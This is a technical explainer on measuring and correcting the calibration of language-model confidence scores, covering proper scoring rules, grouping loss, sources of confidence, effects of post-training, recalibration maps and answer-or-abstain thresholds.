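Lower is better. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the system gives it a score of q. The expected penalty is

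0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The average absolute difference between score and outcome doesn't have this property. Its expected value is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1, so it would reward the system for claiming certainty.

Log loss, which Platt scaling minimises, is also proper. A wrong answer adds at most 1 to the sum in the Brier score but can add an unlimited amount to the log loss. As Lane notes, single examples can therefore dominate the log loss, which is a serious problem if some of the test labels are wrong.

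The first three of the table's four sets of scores are for the same 100 answers. The fourth is for another model that also gets 66 of 100 right, but its confidence is more informative. Of its 60 answers with 0.9 confidence, 54 are right, and of its 40 answers with 0.3 confidence, 12 are right.

| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.728 | 0.55 |
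| Recalibrated, 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.636 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.50 |
| Other model, 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.82 |

The last three rows have the same ECE but different Brier scores and log losses. The constant score beats the original scores on both, because the penalty for the original scores' overconfidence outweighed the benefit of distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

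In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to split the Brier score into parts that explain such results. Group the answers by score, and let oₖ be the accuracy of group k and ō the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- *Reliability* is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(sₖ − oₖ)², the squared gap between score and accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better.
- *Resolution* is Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)², which measures how much accuracy differs between groups. Higher is better.
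- *Uncertainty* is ō(1 − ō), which depends only on the overall accuracy.

For the original scores, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.024, the resolution is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024, and the uncertainty is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives 0.246. Recalibration removes the reliability term and leaves the other two unchanged. The recalibrated scores hardly beat the constant one because the resolution is so small. The other model has a resolution of 0.0864.

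The split works only when many answers share a score. If every answer has a different score, each forms its own group with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and reliability then equals the whole Brier score, as Lane points out. In practice an engineer has to bin the scores first, which brings the difficulties already described.

### AUROC measures ranking alone

AUROC, the last column of the table, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The original model has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which form 2,244 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 672 of them, and the scores are tied in 1,140. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 570)/2,244, or 0.55, barely above the 0.5 that a constant score would get.

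Only the order of the scores matters. The forecaster who says 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one has an AUROC of 1 despite her poor calibration. Platt scaling with a positive slope therefore can't change the AUROC, and the first two rows of the table have the same value. (Risk–coverage curves, which show how the error rate changes as a system answers fewer questions, also depend only on the order.)

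ECE and AUROC together would detect both the overconfident model and the constant score, but neither measures differences among answers that have the same score.

### Grouping loss

*Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the patients might belong to two equal-sized groups, one in which everyone has cancer and one in which only 20% do. The 60% score would then be wrong for every patient, even though a reliability diagram would show no error.

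The name for this kind of error is *grouping loss*. Meelis Kull and Peter Flach showed in 2015 that the expected loss under a proper scoring rule has three parts. For the Brier score they are

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Q − Y)²]

S is the score and Y is the outcome. C is the proportion of positive outcomes among all cases with that score, and Q is the true probability of a positive outcome for the individual case, given everything known about it. The first term is the *calibration loss*, which is the same quantity as Murphy's reliability. The second is the *grouping loss*, and the third is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even if every score equalled the true probability.

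In the cancer example, S and C are both 0.6, so the calibration loss is 0. If the two groups are the same size, Q is 1 for half the patients and 0.2 for the rest. Both values differ from C by 0.4, so the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16. The irreducible loss is 0 in the first group and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second, an average of 0.08. The three terms add up to a Brier score of 0.24.

A recalibration map whose only input is the score can bring the calibration loss to 0, but it can't reduce the grouping loss. It can increase the grouping loss if it merges different scores, as isotonic regression does.

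Grouping loss is hard to measure because we can observe outcomes, such as whether a patient has cancer, but not Q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound by dividing cases with similar scores into regions according to their other features. If a score of 0.7 covers two regions of equal size with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, because cases within each region can differ in Q too. They found grouping loss in pretrained image and text classifiers, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

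For a language model, the hidden groups could be questions about famous and obscure people, questions in different languages, or questions with and without an answer.

### Birth dates, popularity and nationality

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for such groups in language models. They turned facts from YAGO, a public knowledge base, into about 10,000 questions each on people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. A birth date counted as correct if the year was right.

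In one test, researchers asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They computed its confidence in each answer with SelfCheckGPT, which involves asking the model the same question several more times. A second program estimates the probability that each new response contradicts the original answer, and the confidence is 1 minus the average of those probabilities.

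The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. Chen and colleagues then split the people by popularity, measured by the number of Wikipedia pages linking to each person's page, and found that calibration was worse for the less popular ones. Calibration differed much more by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

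To address this, Chen and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic regression for each of eight groups of questions. A decision tree used the model's internal representation of each question, rather than nationality or popularity, to group questions on which the confidence was wrong in similar ways. Chen and colleagues then compared the results with those of a single isotonic regression for all questions.

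The next table shows some of the results with SelfCheckGPT. These Brier scores and losses include the squared errors for both "right" and "wrong", so they are twice as large as under the formula above.

| Model and questions | Brier score: original / one map / eight maps | Grouping loss: original / one map / eight maps |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, birth dates | 0.114 / 0.103 / 0.102 | 0.002 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
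| Mistral-7B, composers | 0.242 / 0.203 / 0.190 | 0.010 / 0.011 / 0.000 |
| LLaMA-7B, composers | 0.587 / 0.339 / 0.271 | 0.047 / 0.088 / 0.009 |
| LLaMA-13B, birth dates | 0.645 / 0.310 / 0.266 | 0.030 / 0.040 / 0.002 |

Eight calibration maps gave a lower Brier score than one map in all 17 combinations of model, confidence method and question type that Chen and colleagues tested. However, the single map accounted for most of the reduction in Brier score, and it often raised the estimated grouping loss.

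Using eight calibration maps instead of one barely improved the Brier score for Mistral-7B's birth-date answers, which had shown striking differences by nationality. The estimated grouping loss for these answers was already close to zero. This estimate is a lower bound and an average over everyone in the data, so a small group with terrible calibration can have little effect on it. The improvement was clearer in the reliability curves for the separate popularity and nationality groups, which were closer to the diagonal with eight maps.

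On two sets of open-ended questions, one about common misconceptions and one about medicine, eight maps gave LLaMA-13B a worse Brier score than one map did. Those sets had 1,000 questions or fewer, which may have been too few to fit eight maps separately.

### Subgroups in newer models

The models that Chen and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but later work has found the same kind of problem in newer ones. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 base models from the Qwen-3, Ministral-3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families on four benchmarks. Base models have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

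Researchers trained a small network to place questions close together when the model's confidence was wrong in the same direction, rather than choosing groups in advance. They then averaged the errors of neighbouring questions to find regions of overconfidence and underconfidence. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse of these two regions exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. That region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, calibration was more uneven in larger models.

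Temperature scaling and isotonic regression reduced the overall error but did so less consistently within the regions, and they often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. A correction based on neighbouring questions reduced the error in both kinds of region without this side effect.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration in over 100 languages across eight model families and found that it also differs systematically between English and the other languages. Computing confidence from a model's intermediate layers removed part of this difference.

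*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, even when the groups overlap. A common procedure finds the combination of group and score with the largest squared gap between score and accuracy, weighted by its share of the data. It replaces the score there with the actual accuracy, then repeats the search until all the gaps are small. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, report that industry has made little use of such methods. They say this is because engineers struggle to specify the groups, and because the methods scale poorly and can worsen other measures such as log loss.

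Whether scores look calibrated depends on how the answers are grouped. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) applied multicalibration by topic to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Among answers about computer security with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers, although average confidence was almost the same in both groups.

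Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning. Another language model answered yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from two exam datasets (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two datasets of factual questions (TriviaQA and PopQA).

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
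|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One histogram-binning map | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

A single map produced most of the improvement, as in Chen and colleagues' results. Reasoning groups helped more than topic groups on three of the four sets, and using both worked best on all four. Like any recalibration map, these corrections depend on the questions they were fitted to. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a correction fitted to trivia may work badly when the model discusses politics.

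## Where a language model's confidence comes from and how well recalibration works

A recalibration map needs a raw score, and a language model can supply several. People call all of these scores "confidence", but the scores refer to different events.

| Score | Belongs to | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | One exact wording | The model produces these tokens |
| Stated percentage | An answer | Whatever the prompt asks about, usually that the answer is correct |
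| Agreement among samples | A meaning | Another sampled answer has the same meaning |
| P(True) | An answer | The proposed answer is correct |
| P(IK), for "I know" | A question | A newly sampled answer will be correct |

### Token probabilities

The probability a language model assigns to an exact string reflects both uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about how to word the answer. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because a single letter is the whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest gave well-calibrated probabilities to lettered options. Calibration usually improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt.

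They then replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell and calibration became much worse, since even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When every option is a concrete answer, the model only has to compare the options, which it can do without a good estimate of whether any of them is right.

### Stated percentages

A stated percentage is generated text, so a model that writes "90%" might have written "80%" on another run. But asking for one works through any chat interface. In *Safety-Flag*, a test of models as content moderators, Hu (2026) could record only a verdict and a stated confidence for gpt-5.4-mini, because OpenAI's interface hides that model's token probabilities.

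Whether stated percentages are better calibrated than token probabilities depends on the task. Hu asked models whether to flag content as unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ECE was 0.086 with stated confidence and 0.195 with token probabilities. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had the same model rate texts from 0 to 100 for qualities such as politeness. There, stated confidence was the worse calibrated of the two, with an ECE of 0.459 against 0.180 for token probabilities. The results probably differ because the moderation task has only two answers and the model got 80% of them right, so high stated percentages were close to its actual accuracy. In the rating task, an answer counted as correct only if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points, and the model was right much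 less often.

### Agreement among samples and semantic entropy

Sampling a model several times shows how much its answers vary. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such arbitrary errors *confabulations*. Their method for detecting them has three steps:

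1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Another language model makes this judgment.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute the entropy, −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

A simpler version uses each group's share of the samples as P(c), so it needs only the text of the answers. If six of the ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D, the *semantic entropy* is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Ten different wordings of G12C would also give 2.30 if the program compared strings instead of meanings.

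Semantic entropy measures uncertainty about a question, and a recalibration map such as Platt scaling could convert it into a probability. The share of samples that agree with an answer, 0.6 for G12C, can be used directly as a confidence score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five question sets with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The grouping can fail, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and made a sound answer look uncertain. More seriously, a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample has a semantic entropy of 0. The tests also left out unanswerable questions. One of the five sets was the older version of SQuAD, a reading test whose later version adds them.

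### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues computed *P(True)* by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and taking the probability the model assigned to "(A)". Without solved examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With twenty examples, the scores were reasonably calibrated, but they improved less at separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers.

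P(True) is not reliably calibrated on other models and tasks. On Wang and colleagues' rating tasks, its ECE was between 0.36 and 0.69 for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A system can compute *P(IK)* from the question alone, before writing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the answers to a question were correct, the training data included that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the model to predict the label from the question.

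On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864 for separating questions the model usually got right from the rest. On other tasks it was poorly calibrated, and usually too low. Its AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for predicting the last word of a passage. Training on four kinds of task instead of one raised the last-word AUROC to 0.853.

P(IK) estimates a particular model's success rate, which need not reflect knowledge. In an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking numbers at random.

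### Why pretrained models tend to be calibrated

Most language models begin with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward a model for correctly answering 70% of the questions on which 70% of its sampled answers agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why this often happens anyway in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*.

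Pretraining minimises log loss, and miscalibration leaves that loss higher than it needs to be. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its most likely meaning a total probability of 0.7, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string with that meaning by the same factor, until the total is 0.6, and raising the others in proportion would reduce the average log loss by

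0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible but has only partial theoretical support.

The model must make such an adjustment one token at a time, starting with the first, so before it writes anything it needs information about how likely its answer is to have each meaning. It may have that information for a simple trivia question, but it usually doesn't when it has to work through a long calculation, because the final answer depends on steps it has not yet produced.

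The theory predicts that pretrained models will be calibrated when they answer directly, but it makes no such prediction for models trained with reinforcement learning or models that reason before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share of answers that had the most common meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters.

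In a further test, the researchers added a small set of trainable weights to several models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of each model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was more accurate. The prediction doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an engineer could use it to guess where a pretrained model will be calibrated before grading any of its answers.

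### How post-training disturbs calibration

*Post-training* turns a pretrained model into a chatbot or a reasoning model. Part of it is often reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs. This removes the incentive to keep probabilities accurate. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its expected reward is

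0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. Always giving the first answer earns the most reward, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

The type of post-training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one trained further on example conversations, and one that had then gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The first two, trained only with log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was strongly miscalibrated.

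*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the combined effect of post-training on six open models. It used the token probabilities of all four options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and ran the post-trained models with both plain text and the chat format that marks who is speaking.

| Model | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained, plain text | ECE, post-trained, chat format |
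|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made the probabilities less well calibrated, even though accuracy rose for every model. The chat format added a smaller calibration error.

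They also found that models state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. The average stated percentage was 18 points higher when the same answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation than in the user's. The effect was 35 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Putting the answer in the user's turn before asking for a percentage therefore reduces overconfidence without any fitting.

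### How reasoning changes the score

Writing out reasoning before answering, known as *chain of thought*, worsens calibration even in pretrained models. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it made these models underconfident on school maths problems. The most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of them.

Training also changes where in a solution confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same maths problems. They trained the first on correct solutions from a larger model. For the second, they used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and the larger model supplies target probabilities for each token. For the third, they used reinforcement learning with a reward for right answers. They measured confidence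 by how sharply the next-token probabilities concentrate on a few candidates.

Li and colleagues first computed this score before the model had written anything, and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. The average AUROC was 0.594 for the original model, 0.526 after training on solutions, 0.644 after distillation and 0.320 after reinforcement learning. At 0.320 the ranking is partly reversed, so scores tended to be higher on problems the model failed to solve. Temperature scaling can't correct a reversed ranking, but Platt scaling could, by fitting a negative slope.

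The results were different once the solutions were finished. Li and colleagues kept the 10% of solutions with the highest average confidence and took a majority vote among them. Accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning but fell by about 5 points for the other two. The distilled model's confidence had gradually become higher for wrong solutions than for right ones.

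An engineer would therefore have to fit a new map after each change in training and for each point at which the system reads the score. These experiments measured how well confidence ranks problems and solutions, not how well it matches accuracy, and they covered only maths.

### What a single map can repair

Kadavath and colleagues found early evidence that miscalibration from post-training can be simple to correct. A model they had trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

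Hu's moderation benchmark combines about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. Six open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters classified each item as one to flag or not. Hu then fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. Across 20 random splits, temperature scaling reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9.0 lowers a confidence of 99% to about 62%.

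Llama-3.1-8B had that highest temperature. Before the correction, its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged 85% of the harmless items and would still flag 85% with the temperature applied.

Temperature scaling did much worse in Wang and colleagues' study. They tested eight models on 14 qualities of text, including politeness, formality and hate speech, and fitted each recalibration map on 1,000 examples per data set. The table shows averages for the stated percentages of four models accessed through APIs.

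| Model | ECE: original / temperature / Platt | Brier score: original / temperature / Platt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 / 0.256 / 0.031 | 0.485 / 0.249 / 0.157 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 / 0.251 / 0.023 | 0.376 / 0.258 / 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 / 0.212 / 0.024 | 0.419 / 0.251 / 0.193 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 / 0.225 / 0.018 | 0.493 / 0.250 / 0.179 |

The floor at 0.5 explains most of the difference between the two maps. Most of the ratings were wrong, but the models usually stated high confidence, so temperature scaling could at best push their confidence toward 0.5. A constant confidence of 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, close to all four values in the table. Platt scaling could lower the confidence further, to match the actual accuracy. In Hu's test, every model was right more than half the time, and the floor did no harm.

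Platt scaling gave a lower Brier score than temperature scaling for all four models in the table, and cut the original score by more than half each time. Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They call the Brier scores after Platt scaling "disproportionately high" and argue that the map squeezes all the confidence scores into a narrow range near the average accuracy. It does squeeze them, but that is because the original percentages contained little information about which ratings were right. If its slope is positive, Platt scaling also keeps the confidence scores in the same order as temperature scaling does.

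By a rough calculation, GPT-5-mini's stated percentages improved the Brier score by at most about 0.03 over a constant score equal to the model's accuracy on each data set. The calculation assumes that temperature scaling moved nearly all of the model's scores to 0.5. The remaining ECE of 0.256 is then the average distance between 0.5 and the accuracy on each data set, so the constant score would have a Brier score of at most 0.25 − 0.256², or about 0.18. Platt scaling achieved 0.157.

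Wang and colleagues also show that relying on such percentages can distort a result. They used GPT-5-nano to judge whether sentences from the US Federal Reserve's meeting minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, and related the results to changes in consumer prices. The regression coefficient was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the model's labels above 90% confidence. The filter was meant to remove errors, but it moved the estimate further from the human one. Recalibrating with an increasing map would not help a researcher who kept the same number of top-scoring sentences, because they would be the same sentences.

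Recalibration normally changes a number, which a chatbot's user may never see. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, carry the correction over into the wording. Their system estimates how confident an answer would sound to readers, applies Platt scaling to that estimate, and has a language model rewrite the answer with a phrase that suits the new value, such as "probably". On questions like those used for fitting, this improved calibration by up to 58% across five open models. (Developers can also train a model to state better percentages in the first place.)

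### Which models the figures cover

Published calibration results lag behind the models people use. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, small versions of a 2025 model, and had only the confidence percentages in the models' output. Hu left the expected calibration error for gpt-5.4-mini blank because its token probabilities were unavailable, and used the larger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only to check the labels. Neither study measured the calibration of a closed developer's flagship model.

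Most of the evidence about causes comes from smaller open models, because researchers need the pretrained version for comparison and developers of closed models rarely release it. Li and colleagues' results come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and Shen's study of stated confidence covers only small models.

### Maps that depend on the task or the input

Fitting a single temperature requires labelled answers from each new task, which an engineer often doesn't have. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, train a small network to predict the temperature from the questions alone. They train it on several tasks with known answers. For a new task, the network predicts a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each unlabelled question, and the average of these predictions is the temperature for the whole task.

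This adds about 0.5% to the running time. A network trained for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. However, the new task must resemble the training tasks, and a score with two outcomes still cannot fall below one half.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predict a separate temperature for every token. They argue that training with human feedback disturbs calibration by different amounts in different places, so a single temperature can't correct it. On three benchmarks, their method improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. Two answers with the same raw score can receive different temperatures, so this kind of recalibration can also change which answers rank highest.

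Shen and colleagues found that one temperature per task calibrated language models better than one per question, so a finer correction isn't always better. A temperature for each question can reflect real differences between questions. But the network that predicts it has only one example to work from, whereas averaging over a task reduces the network's errors.

In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) set the temperature by comparing a model's original prediction with its judgment when asked to reflect on that prediction. They report better calibration on difficult questions that require reasoning.

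## Turning confidence into a decision to answer or abstain

A system can use its confidence scores to decide which questions to answer. It gives its answer when the score is at least a threshold t and abstains otherwise. This is called *selective prediction*, or prediction with a reject option. The operator can send the remaining questions to a person or to a slower program that uses more computation.

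### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk* is its error rate on those:

coverage(t) = (answers with sᵢ ≥ t) / (all questions)

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with sᵢ ≥ t) / (answers with sᵢ ≥ t)

Two of the models used earlier to compare metrics are each right on 66 of 100 questions and each give 60 of their answers a score of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, both have a coverage of 60%. The original model gets 18 of those 60 wrong, so its selective risk is 30%, not much below the 34% it would have if it answered everything. The other model gets 6 wrong, so its selective risk is 10%.

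Trying every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it is a common summary, and lower is better. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, point out that this summary can mislead when two curves cross, because the better model then depends on the coverage the operator needs. They plot the curves of three accurate image classifiers. At a 2% error rate, one can answer 62% of cases and another only 36%. The third's error rate never falls below 5% at any threshold, and at low coverage a stricter threshold raises it, because some of the model's most confident predictions are wrong.

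### Choosing the threshold from costs

C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in research on character recognition that began in 1957. As Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets out the problem, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs some fixed amount c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is below c, that is, when

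p > 1 − c

If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.8. The same reasoning applies to an exam that awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −k for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above k/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.67 for k = 2 and 0.9 for k = 9.

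Chow's rule depends only on whether p is above or below the threshold. When c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. A recalibration map used only for this decision has to be accurate near 0.8 but can be quite wrong elsewhere.

Operators often can't say how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. They may instead limit the selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) and seek the highest coverage (the share of questions answered), or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form in every case. The system answers when the chance of error is below a cutoff, abstains when it is above,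 and may have to choose at random when it is equal to it. The confidence score need not be a probability, as long as it ranks questions by their chance of error.

The cutoffs can differ a lot, though, because a limit on the average error rate allows answers that are probably wrong if enough safe ones offset them. Suppose the operator of the second model above allows a selective risk of 20%. The 60 answers with a score of 0.9 have a risk of only 10%, so the system can add 12 of the other 40 at random, each with a 70% chance of being wrong. The expected number of errors is then 6 + 8.4 = 14.4 out of 72, or exactly 20%. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would reject all 40.

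### Why an increasing map leaves the curve unchanged

Recalibration changes the scores, so it might seem to help a system choose better questions to answer. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map can't do this. The argument is short:

1. If h is strictly increasing, then sᵢ ≥ t exactly when h(sᵢ) ≥ h(t). The threshold h(t) on the new scores therefore selects the same answers as t on the raw scores.
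2. Now take any threshold on the new scores that selects at least one answer, and let t be the lowest raw score among the selected answers. Any answer with a raw score of t or more has a new score at least as high as theirs, so the threshold selects it too. The selected answers are exactly those with sᵢ ≥ t.
3. Both scales therefore offer the same sets of answers. Coverage and selective risk depend only on the set, so the risk–coverage curve is the same.

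The AUROC also stays the same, since it depends only on the order of the scores.

Temperature scaling of a single score is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling with a positive slope. In the worked example with a = 0.5 and b = −1, a raw threshold of 0.95 is equivalent to a calibrated threshold of 0.62, so the system answers the same questions with either. If the engineer leaves the threshold at 0.8 after recalibrating, the system answers only when its raw confidence is above 0.99, instead of above 0.8. The error rate may well fall, but raising the raw threshold to 0.99 would have had the same effect.

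### Maps that can change the order

The proof fails for any map that is not strictly increasing or that uses more than the score.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning can give answers with different confidence scores the same calibrated score, and no threshold can then separate them. In the worst cases Shen tested, isotonic regression left a single confidence level, so the system could only answer everything or nothing. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against using histogram binning for selective prediction because the choice among tied answers is effectively random.

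Platt scaling with a negative slope reverses the ranking of the confidence scores, which changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A. For the reasoning model whose early confidence had an AUROC of 0.320, this would raise the AUROC to 0.680.

A less obvious exception concerns temperature scaling when the model chooses among three or more options and the confidence score is the top option's softmax probability. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two questions:

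| Logits of the three options | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The model is more confident about the question in the top row at T = 1, and about the one below it at T = 3. In the top question, one option is clearly the most probable and the other two are equally probable. In the other question, two options are almost tied and the third is far less probable. Raising the temperature brings both of the less probable options in the top question closer to the leading one. In the other question, only the third option gains much, because the first two are already almost equal. The predicted options don't change, but a system that answers only the question with the higher confidence would switch from the top question to the other.

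Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two questions have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That doesn't quite follow, because a single crossing between 1 and the fitted temperature is enough to reverse the order of the two questions. Their experiments give better evidence, since temperature scaling clearly lowered the ECE of three networks on a set of photographs in 100 classes but left their selective performance largely unchanged. Cattelan and Silva cite a large study of image classifiers in which the usual temperature fit improved selection for some models and worsened it for others.

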